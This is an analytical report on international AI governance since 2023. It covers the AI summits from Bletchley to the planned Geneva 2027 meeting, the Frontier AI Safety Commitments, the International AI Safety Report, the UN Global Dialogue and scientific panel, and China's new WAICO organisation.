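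Rishi Sunak's government chose the guests and the subject, which was the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Ritchie and colleagues count 27 countries in attendance, presumably leaving out the host. About 150 people came, with heads of AI companies and well-known researchers prominent among them and few campaigners. More than 100 organisations, including trade unions, signed an open letter protesting that the summit shut out the workers and communities already affected by AI.

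The most disputed invitation went to China. Sunak's predecessor Liz Truss urged him to withdraw it, but he argued that a serious discussion of AI had to include the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the non-binding declaration alongside the United States. The signatories acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to keep meeting.

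On the second day Sunak met a smaller group. Ten countries, the European Union and the main AI companies backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. China was not among them. The British chair published the plan as his own statement of the outcome. Britain had thus involved fewer participants in acting on the problem than in agreeing that it existed.

### Seoul, 2024, and the companies' promises

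South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to safety as official themes. The same ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration after an online leaders' session. Ministers from a larger group met in person the next day and issued a statement in the name of 27 countries and the European Union. They agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk, beyond which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the following summit in France.

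China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. The significance of this is unclear. China had signed at Bletchley six months earlier, and it may have objected to the wording or to joining a text after the leaders had adopted theirs without it. The Beijing company Zhipu did join the pledge that turned out to be Seoul's most important result.

This pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was initially signed by 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, explaining how it would assess severe risks, at what thresholds it would consider them intolerable and what it would do as a model approached those thresholds. It would not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risks below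 those thresholds. The companies also promised to share more with governments than with the public, unless doing so would create a risk.

It is easier to check whether a company published a framework than whether it kept its other commitments. By the French summit in February 2025, a little over half of the 20 companies had published one, several of them in the ten days before it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with frameworks that year. Neither the French company Mistral nor Zhipu was among them. Each company set its own thresholds, so one could keep its promise with a much looser framework than another's, and the summit's hosts created no body to compare the frameworks.

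In the best-known accusation of a breach, 60 British parliamentarians wrote in August 2025 that Google had broken the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety testing at the same time. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. It had published a short account some weeks after the release. Because the pledge set no deadline for such reports, the two sides could disagree about whether this was enough, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

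Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, still count the pledge among the series' main achievements. They argue that the regular meetings gave companies a deadline and their internal safety teams more influence, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on what the companies had promised. The link to the code is the better evidence, because anyone can compare the texts, while mainly insiders can see the influence on safety teams. Some of the memo's writers were insiders themselves, including Google DeepMind employees and a former adviser to Sunak, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it. They finished the memo before the French summit, when many of the frameworks did not yet exist.

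### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley the governments also backed a report on the state of the science and asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to lead it. Bengio's team was to summarise research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and on ways of reducing those risks, without recommending policy. Participating governments nominated experts to an advisory panel, later joined by nominees of the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

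An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared just before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by people who attended the New Delhi summit, calls the latest findings "notably concrete" on methods for testing models and limiting the dangers. Bengio's team covered AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and acknowledged that the tests were still immature.

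The report has kept the same subject even though the summits' focus has changed. Governments do not negotiate its text line by line, as they do the summaries of the UN's climate panel, so a new host or a new American president has no obvious opportunity to weaken it. The drawback is that no government has to accept its contents. Bengio presented the second edition in New Delhi, where the governments then adopted a declaration that did not mention it. By then the United Nations had also set up its own scientific panel.

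### Paris, 2025

France replaced "safety" with "action" in the event's name and invited far more people. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, including many more researchers, artists, campaigners and small companies than at Bletchley. The summit covered five themes: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and international governance. Before the summit, Velasco and colleagues had warned that this breadth could draw the series into old disputes, such as those over social media, that needed different participants.

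Much of the attention went to funding. Macron announced plans for €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and governments, foundations and companies launched a fund for AI in the public interest. The final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, dealt with access, jobs, energy use and the environment. On safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' commitments, but they did not add to those commitments or include the common thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

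About 60 countries signed, along with the European Union and the African Union's executive body. China, which had refused in Seoul, sent a vice-premier and signed. The United States and Britain, the two governments most closely associated with the first summit, refused, apparently for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance, representing the new American administration, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". A British spokesman said that the government agreed with much of the text but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, a subject Britain had put on the agenda in 2023.

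Some of the companies were also dissatisfied. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency about the pace of development. His criticism resembled Britain's, although his position was unusual because his company both builds frontier models and warns about them.

### New Delhi, 2026

India widened attendance further. Brookings contrasts the closed first summit with the 300,000 people who came to the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and reports that S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, described this as a deliberate effort to democratise the event. The public mainly got an exhibition and a long programme of talks, and the same commentary calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Civil society groups held sessions on safety, testing and transparency beside the official meetings. Fortune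 (2026) put the investment promised by companies at $200 billion and judged the week "thinner on binding commitments". A group of AI companies did make a new pledge, to share anonymised findings about how people use their products and to test models better in more languages, but it committed them to much less than the Seoul pledge had.

The declaration groups the governments' aims under seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. India, the host, had prepared for a wide agreement. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and six times the signatories only "take note" of a charter, a platform or a set of principles, the phrase the UN General Assembly had used to avoid committing itself to the São Paulo guidelines. They describe "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as a foundation for trust, but the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear.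 A revised draft held by the Council of the EU (2026) ends with the same two paragraphs as the final text, followed by a list of endorsers that contains only the placeholders A, B and C. India had therefore settled at least the conclusion before it collected the names.

Press reports give between 88 and 92 endorsers because the list kept growing after the summit closed. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced 88 on 21 February, and Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks these down into 86 countries and two international organisations. An early official copy, the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), adds Bangladesh, for a total of 89. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) puts the total at 91 on 24 February, after Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The list published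 by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) adds Colombia, for a total of 92. It must date from after 24 February, and Brookings' remark on 12 March that the United States had joined 91 others suggests the total had reached 92 by then.

The correct figure is 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances projects in poor rural areas.

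The United States, China, Russia, Britain, Israel and Iran all endorsed the text. China did so although few of its officials or companies attended the summit, which coincided with the Lunar New Year holiday. A year earlier, Beijing had sent a vice-premier to the Paris summit. Endorsing the text required almost no concession from China, because the text was voluntary and the government already supported wider access to AI.

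The American signature is more surprising after Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, repeated in New Delhi that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI. He also offered American chips, cloud services and models to countries that wanted more control over their own AI, supported by new export finance and a "Tech Corps" within the Peace Corps. Brookings interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. A commercial motive is at least as plausible, since the attendees were potential customers.

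### Did breadth cost the summits their content?

The subject widened as the list of signatories grew.

| Summit | Main subject | Who adopted the text | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of the most advanced models | 28 countries and the EU | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU; ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU | China |
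| Paris, February 2025 | Public interest, work, culture, trust and governance | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union's executive | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, skills, growth and investment | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye |

Critics conclude that the organisers gave up substance to win broader support. A text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran can all endorse within a few days is unlikely to commit any of them to much. Meanwhile, the summits stopped producing what had made the series distinctive, such as joint testing, company pledges with deadlines and work on common thresholds. Velasco and colleagues defended the original focus because no other international forum was dedicated to the most capable systems, and proposed protecting it with a separate track for the leading AI countries and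 companies. On this view, losing that focus also harms people in poor countries, who would suffer as much as anyone from a catastrophic AI failure and have fewer means to protect themselves.

The opposing argument is that such a narrow group had no claim to speak for others. Ten countries and the European Union, nearly all of them rich, adopted the leaders' declaration in Seoul. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven international agreements and statements on AI, including those of Bletchley and Seoul, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. Many governments also see a different danger as more pressing. Brookings describes a widespread fear that high costs, regulation or products designed for other languages and conditions will exclude countries from AI altogether. To these governments, a summit that discusses only catastrophe may look like a meeting of people who already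 have the technology. Even Velasco and colleagues concede that a purely safety-based agenda could seem too negative, and that a mandate is stronger when the participants have explicitly agreed to it.

The New Delhi summit only partly answered that complaint. Its endorsers include 12 African countries, up from three at Bletchley. But Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, signed in Paris and are not on the Indian list, and neither are Pakistan and Argentina. No available evidence shows that any endorser outside the host's drafting circle changed the text. Governments in the Global South gained a place among the signatories and a host from their own ranks, but this is less than a share in setting the summit's agenda.

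The critics' explanation is also incomplete, because the newcomers did not impose the thinner texts on the founders. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The hosts had widened the subject before anybody signed. France announced its five themes months before the Paris meeting, and India chose its own. American policy also changed between Seoul and Paris. The United States refused a text with about 60 signatories and a year later endorsed one with 90, so the number of other countries was not the reason for its refusal. The wording may have become soft enough for the United States to return, which also made it easy for other countries to endorse. The evidence cannot separate these effects, because the hosts, the American government and the guest list all changed together.

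Safety work has continued since the declarations dropped it. The American institute for AI safety, founded after Bletchley, has removed "safety" from its name but still convenes an international network of such institutes. Bengio's report and the companies' frameworks also continue. Specialists can sustain all three without 90 signatures. The summits had added the attention of presidents and chief executives, and a date by which companies had to show something. Britain's refusal to sign in Paris and Amodei's complaint suggest that those who most valued this have lost the most faith in the series, while governments that joined later have had their first reason to take it seriously.

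### Geneva, 2027

Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that his country would host the next summit and that the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The Geneva AI Summit will be at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the federal communications office, names two priorities. The first is AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the second, which brings back the word "safe", is the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

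On 12 August the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead the preparations, shape the summit's direction and bring in senior participants. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and states that sponsors will have no influence over the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. NETmundial had no such rule, although ICANN helped to pay for the meeting and its own future was the subject. Switzerland can't match New Delhi's attendance on that budget and does not seem to be trying to.

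Outsiders can take part in the preparations for Geneva, but nobody has promised them a role in drafting the text. Two Swiss-based groups, ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich, held an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April and collected written submissions through an open call. The results went to the government, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). The "Road to Geneva" events are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. This consultation is longer than NETmundial's, but it is about themes, whereas other forums lost people's confidence at the last stage, when a small group finished the wording.

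Swiss officials have stressed different aims to different audiences. In June they said the summit would highlight international law and fundamental rights, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). On 6 July Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance on behalf of about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes rights online. He called for processes in which all stakeholders really take part and, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), said Switzerland would press for the inclusion of developing countries in 2027. *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported that two days later he wanted international regulation kept as lean as possible. At a business forum in Bern on 15 September,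 he said the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

These aims are compatible but would produce different summits, and members of the Swiss parliament have joined the debate. Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported in early October that members from every parliamentary group wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues had gone further, with a motion asking the government to use the Geneva summit to start work on the most ambitious possible binding treaty on severe risks from especially powerful AI. The government shared part of the concern but opposed the motion, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel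 ab* (2026) reported on 13 November.

The government has been more receptive to a separate motion backed by all the parliamentary groups. Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament who helped to bring the motion, writes in his column *Parldigi direkt* that the government hesitated at first but now recommends accepting it. He wants Geneva to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, of the kind that exists for nuclear energy and large banks, and independent laboratories to test models, because manufacturers now largely test their own. As a sponsor, he has an interest in presenting the government as having changed its mind. Since the government opposes the treaty motion, its support for this one probably means that Switzerland is willing to put severe risks on the agenda but not to commit in advance to a negotiation.

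A Geneva text on extreme risks would test whether the New Delhi declaration needed soft wording to win its 92 endorsements. If the host proposes firm wording and most of those governments sign again, critics who thought the broad support depended on soft wording will have been wrong. The more likely difficulty is the United States, which endorsed the Indian declaration only when the text asked for so little, and perhaps for that reason.

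## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo in Geneva, the exhibition centre that will host the Swiss summit a year later. Any UN member state may attend the Dialogue, whereas the host of an AI summit chooses the guests. Governments had promised to create both the Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the UN's Pact for the Future, in September 2024.

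According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, many of the governments behind the Dialogue valued it for its legitimacy, because only the UN lets every country take part in shaping global rules.

### How governments settled the rules

Diplomats in New York negotiated the rules for both bodies from January to August 2025. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that they limited the resolution to non-military AI in the third draft, of 24 June. That draft also asked the president of the General Assembly to appoint co-facilitators, the diplomats who lead UN negotiations, for consultations on a resolution about AI governance. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that negotiators dropped this request in the next draft, published on 17 July. Its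 removal largely explains why the Geneva meeting ended with a summary. Under the final text, the Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary each year on their own authority, and governments do not try to agree on anything until the second year.

The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its main demands for help with building AI capacity and a meaningful part in decisions. The European Union welcomed the panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's openness to non-state groups. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that, at the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group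 of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. It could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution too, but let it pass, then objected four months later when governments mentioned the panel in their review of the World Summit.

Governments gave neither body its own budget. The UN secretariat has to support both from existing resources, and the resolution encourages donors to pay for participants from developing countries and to disclose their contributions.

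### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the selection process. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40 for the Assembly to appoint. He must balance regions and genders and consider governments' nominations. He may recommend no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence.

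The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The rules require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments can question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution gives governments no power to approve or edit the panel's reports.

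The panel wrote its preliminary report in three months and published it about a week before the Geneva meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. Its central argument is that policymakers need evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it.

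The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its work. Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair of the Dialogue, called the report the "minimum consensus" of the 40 experts. Such a report is hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but it probably leaves out warnings that only some members supported. The panel planned shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of different governance instruments, and had begun publishing briefs by November.

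### Who chose the themes

The president of the General Assembly appoints the Dialogue's co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. For 2026 they were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Tammsaar of Estonia, both UN ambassadors. The resolution let them choose the main topics, and they grouped the seven subjects it listed into four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, unequal access to AI, AI safety, and human rights.

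They first consulted through regional, thematic and online meetings, starting in January 2026, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an assessment from the research group Digital Futures Lab, report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the most. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

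The co-chairs scheduled sessions on both safety and human rights. Aneja and Gupta object that these came after the sessions on opportunities and access, and they interpret the order as a sign of the UN's priorities. The timetable only partly supports them, because the first two sessions lasted two hours each and the later two lasted three, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A more practical problem was that the sessions on safety and human rights ran at the same time, so a country with one delegate had to miss one.

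### Who could attend and who could speak

Non-governmental organisations, companies and universities needed accreditation, and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity, although the UN streamed the meeting online. Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* described it as a closed meeting for people the organisers had vetted.

Published attendance figures vary. The co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. At the closing session, Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 member states. Some later accounts repeat 4,200 as the number who took part, but the difference is probably people who registered and did not come.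 *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights and technology, gives a much lower figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. It attributes this figure to the co-chairs but does not explain whom the figure covers.

The programme set aside three and a half hours of plenary time for government statements and one hour for other stakeholders. The remaining sessions were mixed, and each of the four thematic sessions had one chair from a government and one from another stakeholder group. Speakers signed up in advance. The final day ran over time, and López said in closing that she hoped there would be more time to hear everyone, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

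### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so poorer countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
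- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to cooperate.

The first two points largely match the G77's requests. They also repeat the scientific panel's finding that the AI divide comes from countries lacking both access to the technology and the capacity to influence it.

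The co-chairs acknowledged that opinions still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). These disagreements cover most of what governments would have to agree on to act together: which uses of AI to regulate, which problems to tackle first and which body should be responsible.

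Even the agreement on human rights is weaker than it appears. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compared the delegations' submitted statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. Leaving a subject out of a short speech is not the same as opposing it, and all these governments had accepted human rights as a topic when they let the resolution pass. Still, the co-chairs could report convergence on a principle that a large bloc had not raised, because nobody had to sign the result.

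An unsigned text also lets others say what a meeting decided. On 8 July, two months before the summary appeared, Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the Dialogue had "called for" such a system, though the participants had adopted no such call. Xinhua seems to have combined the speeches of UN officials and delegates into a collective demand.

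### What governments wanted from it

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science office, to a meeting that more than 60 ministers attended. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. Aneja and Gupta are wrong to write of the country's "absence", but their description of it as "peripheral" fits. Sending a junior delegate is weak evidence of a government's opinion, but here it is consistent with the American objections at the World Summit review and with Michael Kratsios's rejection of global AI governance in New Delhi.

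Washington had also been convening governments. In late June it held a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI, and, with 34 other countries, signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach. El Salvador joined the initiative there less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, so it evidently saw no conflict between the two.

The G77 sees the Dialogue as a way for its members to take part in decisions that richer countries have so far made without most of them, and to ask for computing power, training and money. China associates itself with the group's statements. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, which represents developing countries, made a more pointed demand for money, calling on governments to back their existing commitments with finance and measurable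 progress.

Russia, which had rejected the NETmundial statement partly because it distrusted the procedure, raised no procedural complaint in its speech at the closing plenary. Its deputy minister objected that the companies that control models, chips and cloud services restrict access to them, and he offered Russian technology to other countries.

### How participants judged it

Those who attended mostly approved of the consultations but doubted that the meeting would lead to action. Aneja and Gupta praised the co-chairs for asking participants how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing forums, and welcomed the choice of two small countries to lead it. But they argued that the UN cannot turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They also argued that researchers and campaigners had already documented many of the harms under discussion. They wanted the Dialogue to separate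 those harms from questions that still need debate, and to use the documented harms as the basis for mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits on companies and governments.

They also questioned its assumption that more access to AI is good for poor countries. In their opinion, this leaves out the questions of who profits when a risky technology spreads and whether AI works in development projects at all. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They saw universal access, together with the ability to set conditions on it, as the one theme on which governments might make real commitments. Both may be right, since governments can agree most easily on an aim that nobody has examined closely.

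In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions jointly called the Dialogue an important start, but found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage with each other directly. They wanted organisers to confirm speakers properly, announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead and help people from the Global South get visas. At a separate meeting the day after the Dialogue, participants asked for more transparency about how the agenda and written contributions are handled.

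The coalitions had also asked the co-chairs to make precaution the starting point for AI development and to list uses that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance. The four areas of convergence include neither. Governments similarly negotiated away campaigners' proposals at the World Summit, but here the two co-chairs, both ambassadors, made the choice without a negotiation between governments.

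Experts convened by the Brookings Institution on 23 July were also divided. Several saw the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder for participants to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. Better organisation would not remove this difficulty.

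### How it differs from the IGF

The Dialogue gives governments more control than the IGF does. Anyone can register for the IGF, and participants propose and run many of its sessions. At the Dialogue, two ambassadors choose the themes and officials have their own plenary hours. The organisers of both meetings write non-binding summaries, and both meetings depend partly on voluntary contributions. The main difference is that governments expect the Dialogue to lead to an agreement among themselves in its second year, while the IGF negotiates nothing. This gives ministries more reason to take the Dialogue seriously and campaigners more reason to worry about being shut out of its final stage. A panellist on the last day in Geneva wanted organisers of all AI processes to follow the São Paulo guidelines, under which they would consult everyone on the final text.

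### The task for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed on 16 October, are two ambassadors to the UN, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They must hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. The resolution does not define a common understanding or specify whether governments must formally adopt one. The co-chairs must take other stakeholders' contributions into account, but only governments agree on the understandings.

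The results will feed into the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact, scheduled for September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue. Some Brookings experts concluded that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, but the resolution is more ambiguous. In it, governments decided to hold the Dialogue annually but fixed arrangements only for 2026 and 2027. The five coalitions have urged the new co-chairs to attend the IGF in Nairobi this month and consult people outside government there about the agenda for May.

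## China's World AI Conference and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Nine days after the UN Dialogue closed in Geneva, ministers and officials from 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. WAICO is to be a permanent organisation of states, with annual dues, a governing council and a secretariat, whereas the AI summits and the Dialogue are recurring meetings. The Chinese government proposed WAICO, will host it, and timed the signing for the day before its annual AI conference opened in the same city.

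### The Shanghai conference

China has held the World Artificial Intelligence Conference every year since 2018. It is mainly an industry fair, where companies show products and look for investors, and the government now combines it with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. In 2026 it ran from 17 to 20 July. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 1,568 experts attended, including 432 foreign speakers, along with official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes of more than 100 countries, but the city's figure of 102 includes international organisations.

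President Xi Jinping opened the conference in person for the first time, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot showed its Kimi K3 model in the exhibition. As in Wuzhen, a visiting minister could have come as much for business as for governance.

### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the conference on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The proposal built on the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi had announced in 2023. Xi promoted the organisation on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Chinese officials were stepping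 up preparations and inviting everyone to join. Even so, Stan reported that no country had announced its membership before the ceremony.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan and an official from the Russian president's office among the other signatories. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats posted to China signed for the other six.

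It is unclear how governments arrived at the wording. Two days after the ceremony, Hárs (2026), a Hungarian lecturer in international law, noted in the commentary *WAICO emerges* that the text had gone to the invited governments but not to the public. Outsiders saw no drafts, so they cannot tell whether any government except China's changed anything. The day after the signing, when the signatories had already accepted the basic rules, China's planning agency and foreign ministry met them to discuss how to set up and run the organisation and asked for their suggestions, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026).

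### What the agreement provides

Any state may join the World AI Cooperation Organization if the Council approves its application. Magliveras, who went through the agreement article by article, found no criteria for admission. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but still has to pay what it owes.

**Voting.** The member states make decisions in the Council, which meets in plenary once a year and elects its chair with regard to fair regional representation. The secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 29 original signatories were members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would be enough if only 20 members attended and all voted. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just under two-thirds.) With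 37 members, the quorum would be 25 and the smallest majority 17.

Magliveras describes no veto or extra votes for China, so the other members could in principle outvote it. They may hesitate to do so because China hosts the headquarters and will probably cover much of the cost.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras fears that with three members, two could hold a meeting and one could carry a decision. One vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds, so this would work only if the second member abstained. But his broader concern is reasonable, because the Council has yet to adopt financial regulations and set the scale of dues, and a few early members could do both before the rest ratified. The agreement had not taken effect when he wrote on 24 August. Until it does, the countries that Chinese officials call founding members are, strictly speaking,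 signatories.

News of the organisation has been scarce since August. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reports that WAICO's leadership had still not been settled after the eight later countries signed.

Annual dues will follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN postal agency, which has ten classes plus one for its least developed members. The Council may also consider a country's ability to pay. Other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals can contribute too, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims. The organisation may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean selling services. He mentions no cap on voluntary contributions, so China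 could pay far more than its dues.

**Companies and civil society.** Only states can be members. According to SESEC, the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers and may set up working groups. Neither SESEC nor Magliveras mentions observer status for companies, universities or campaign groups. In July 2025, Xu (2025), a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, had anticipated a broader arrangement, with tiers of membership and voting rights for companies. Under the signed terms, a company may help to pay for the organisation but has no right to attend its meetings. Working groups might still bring in outside experts, at the Council's discretion.

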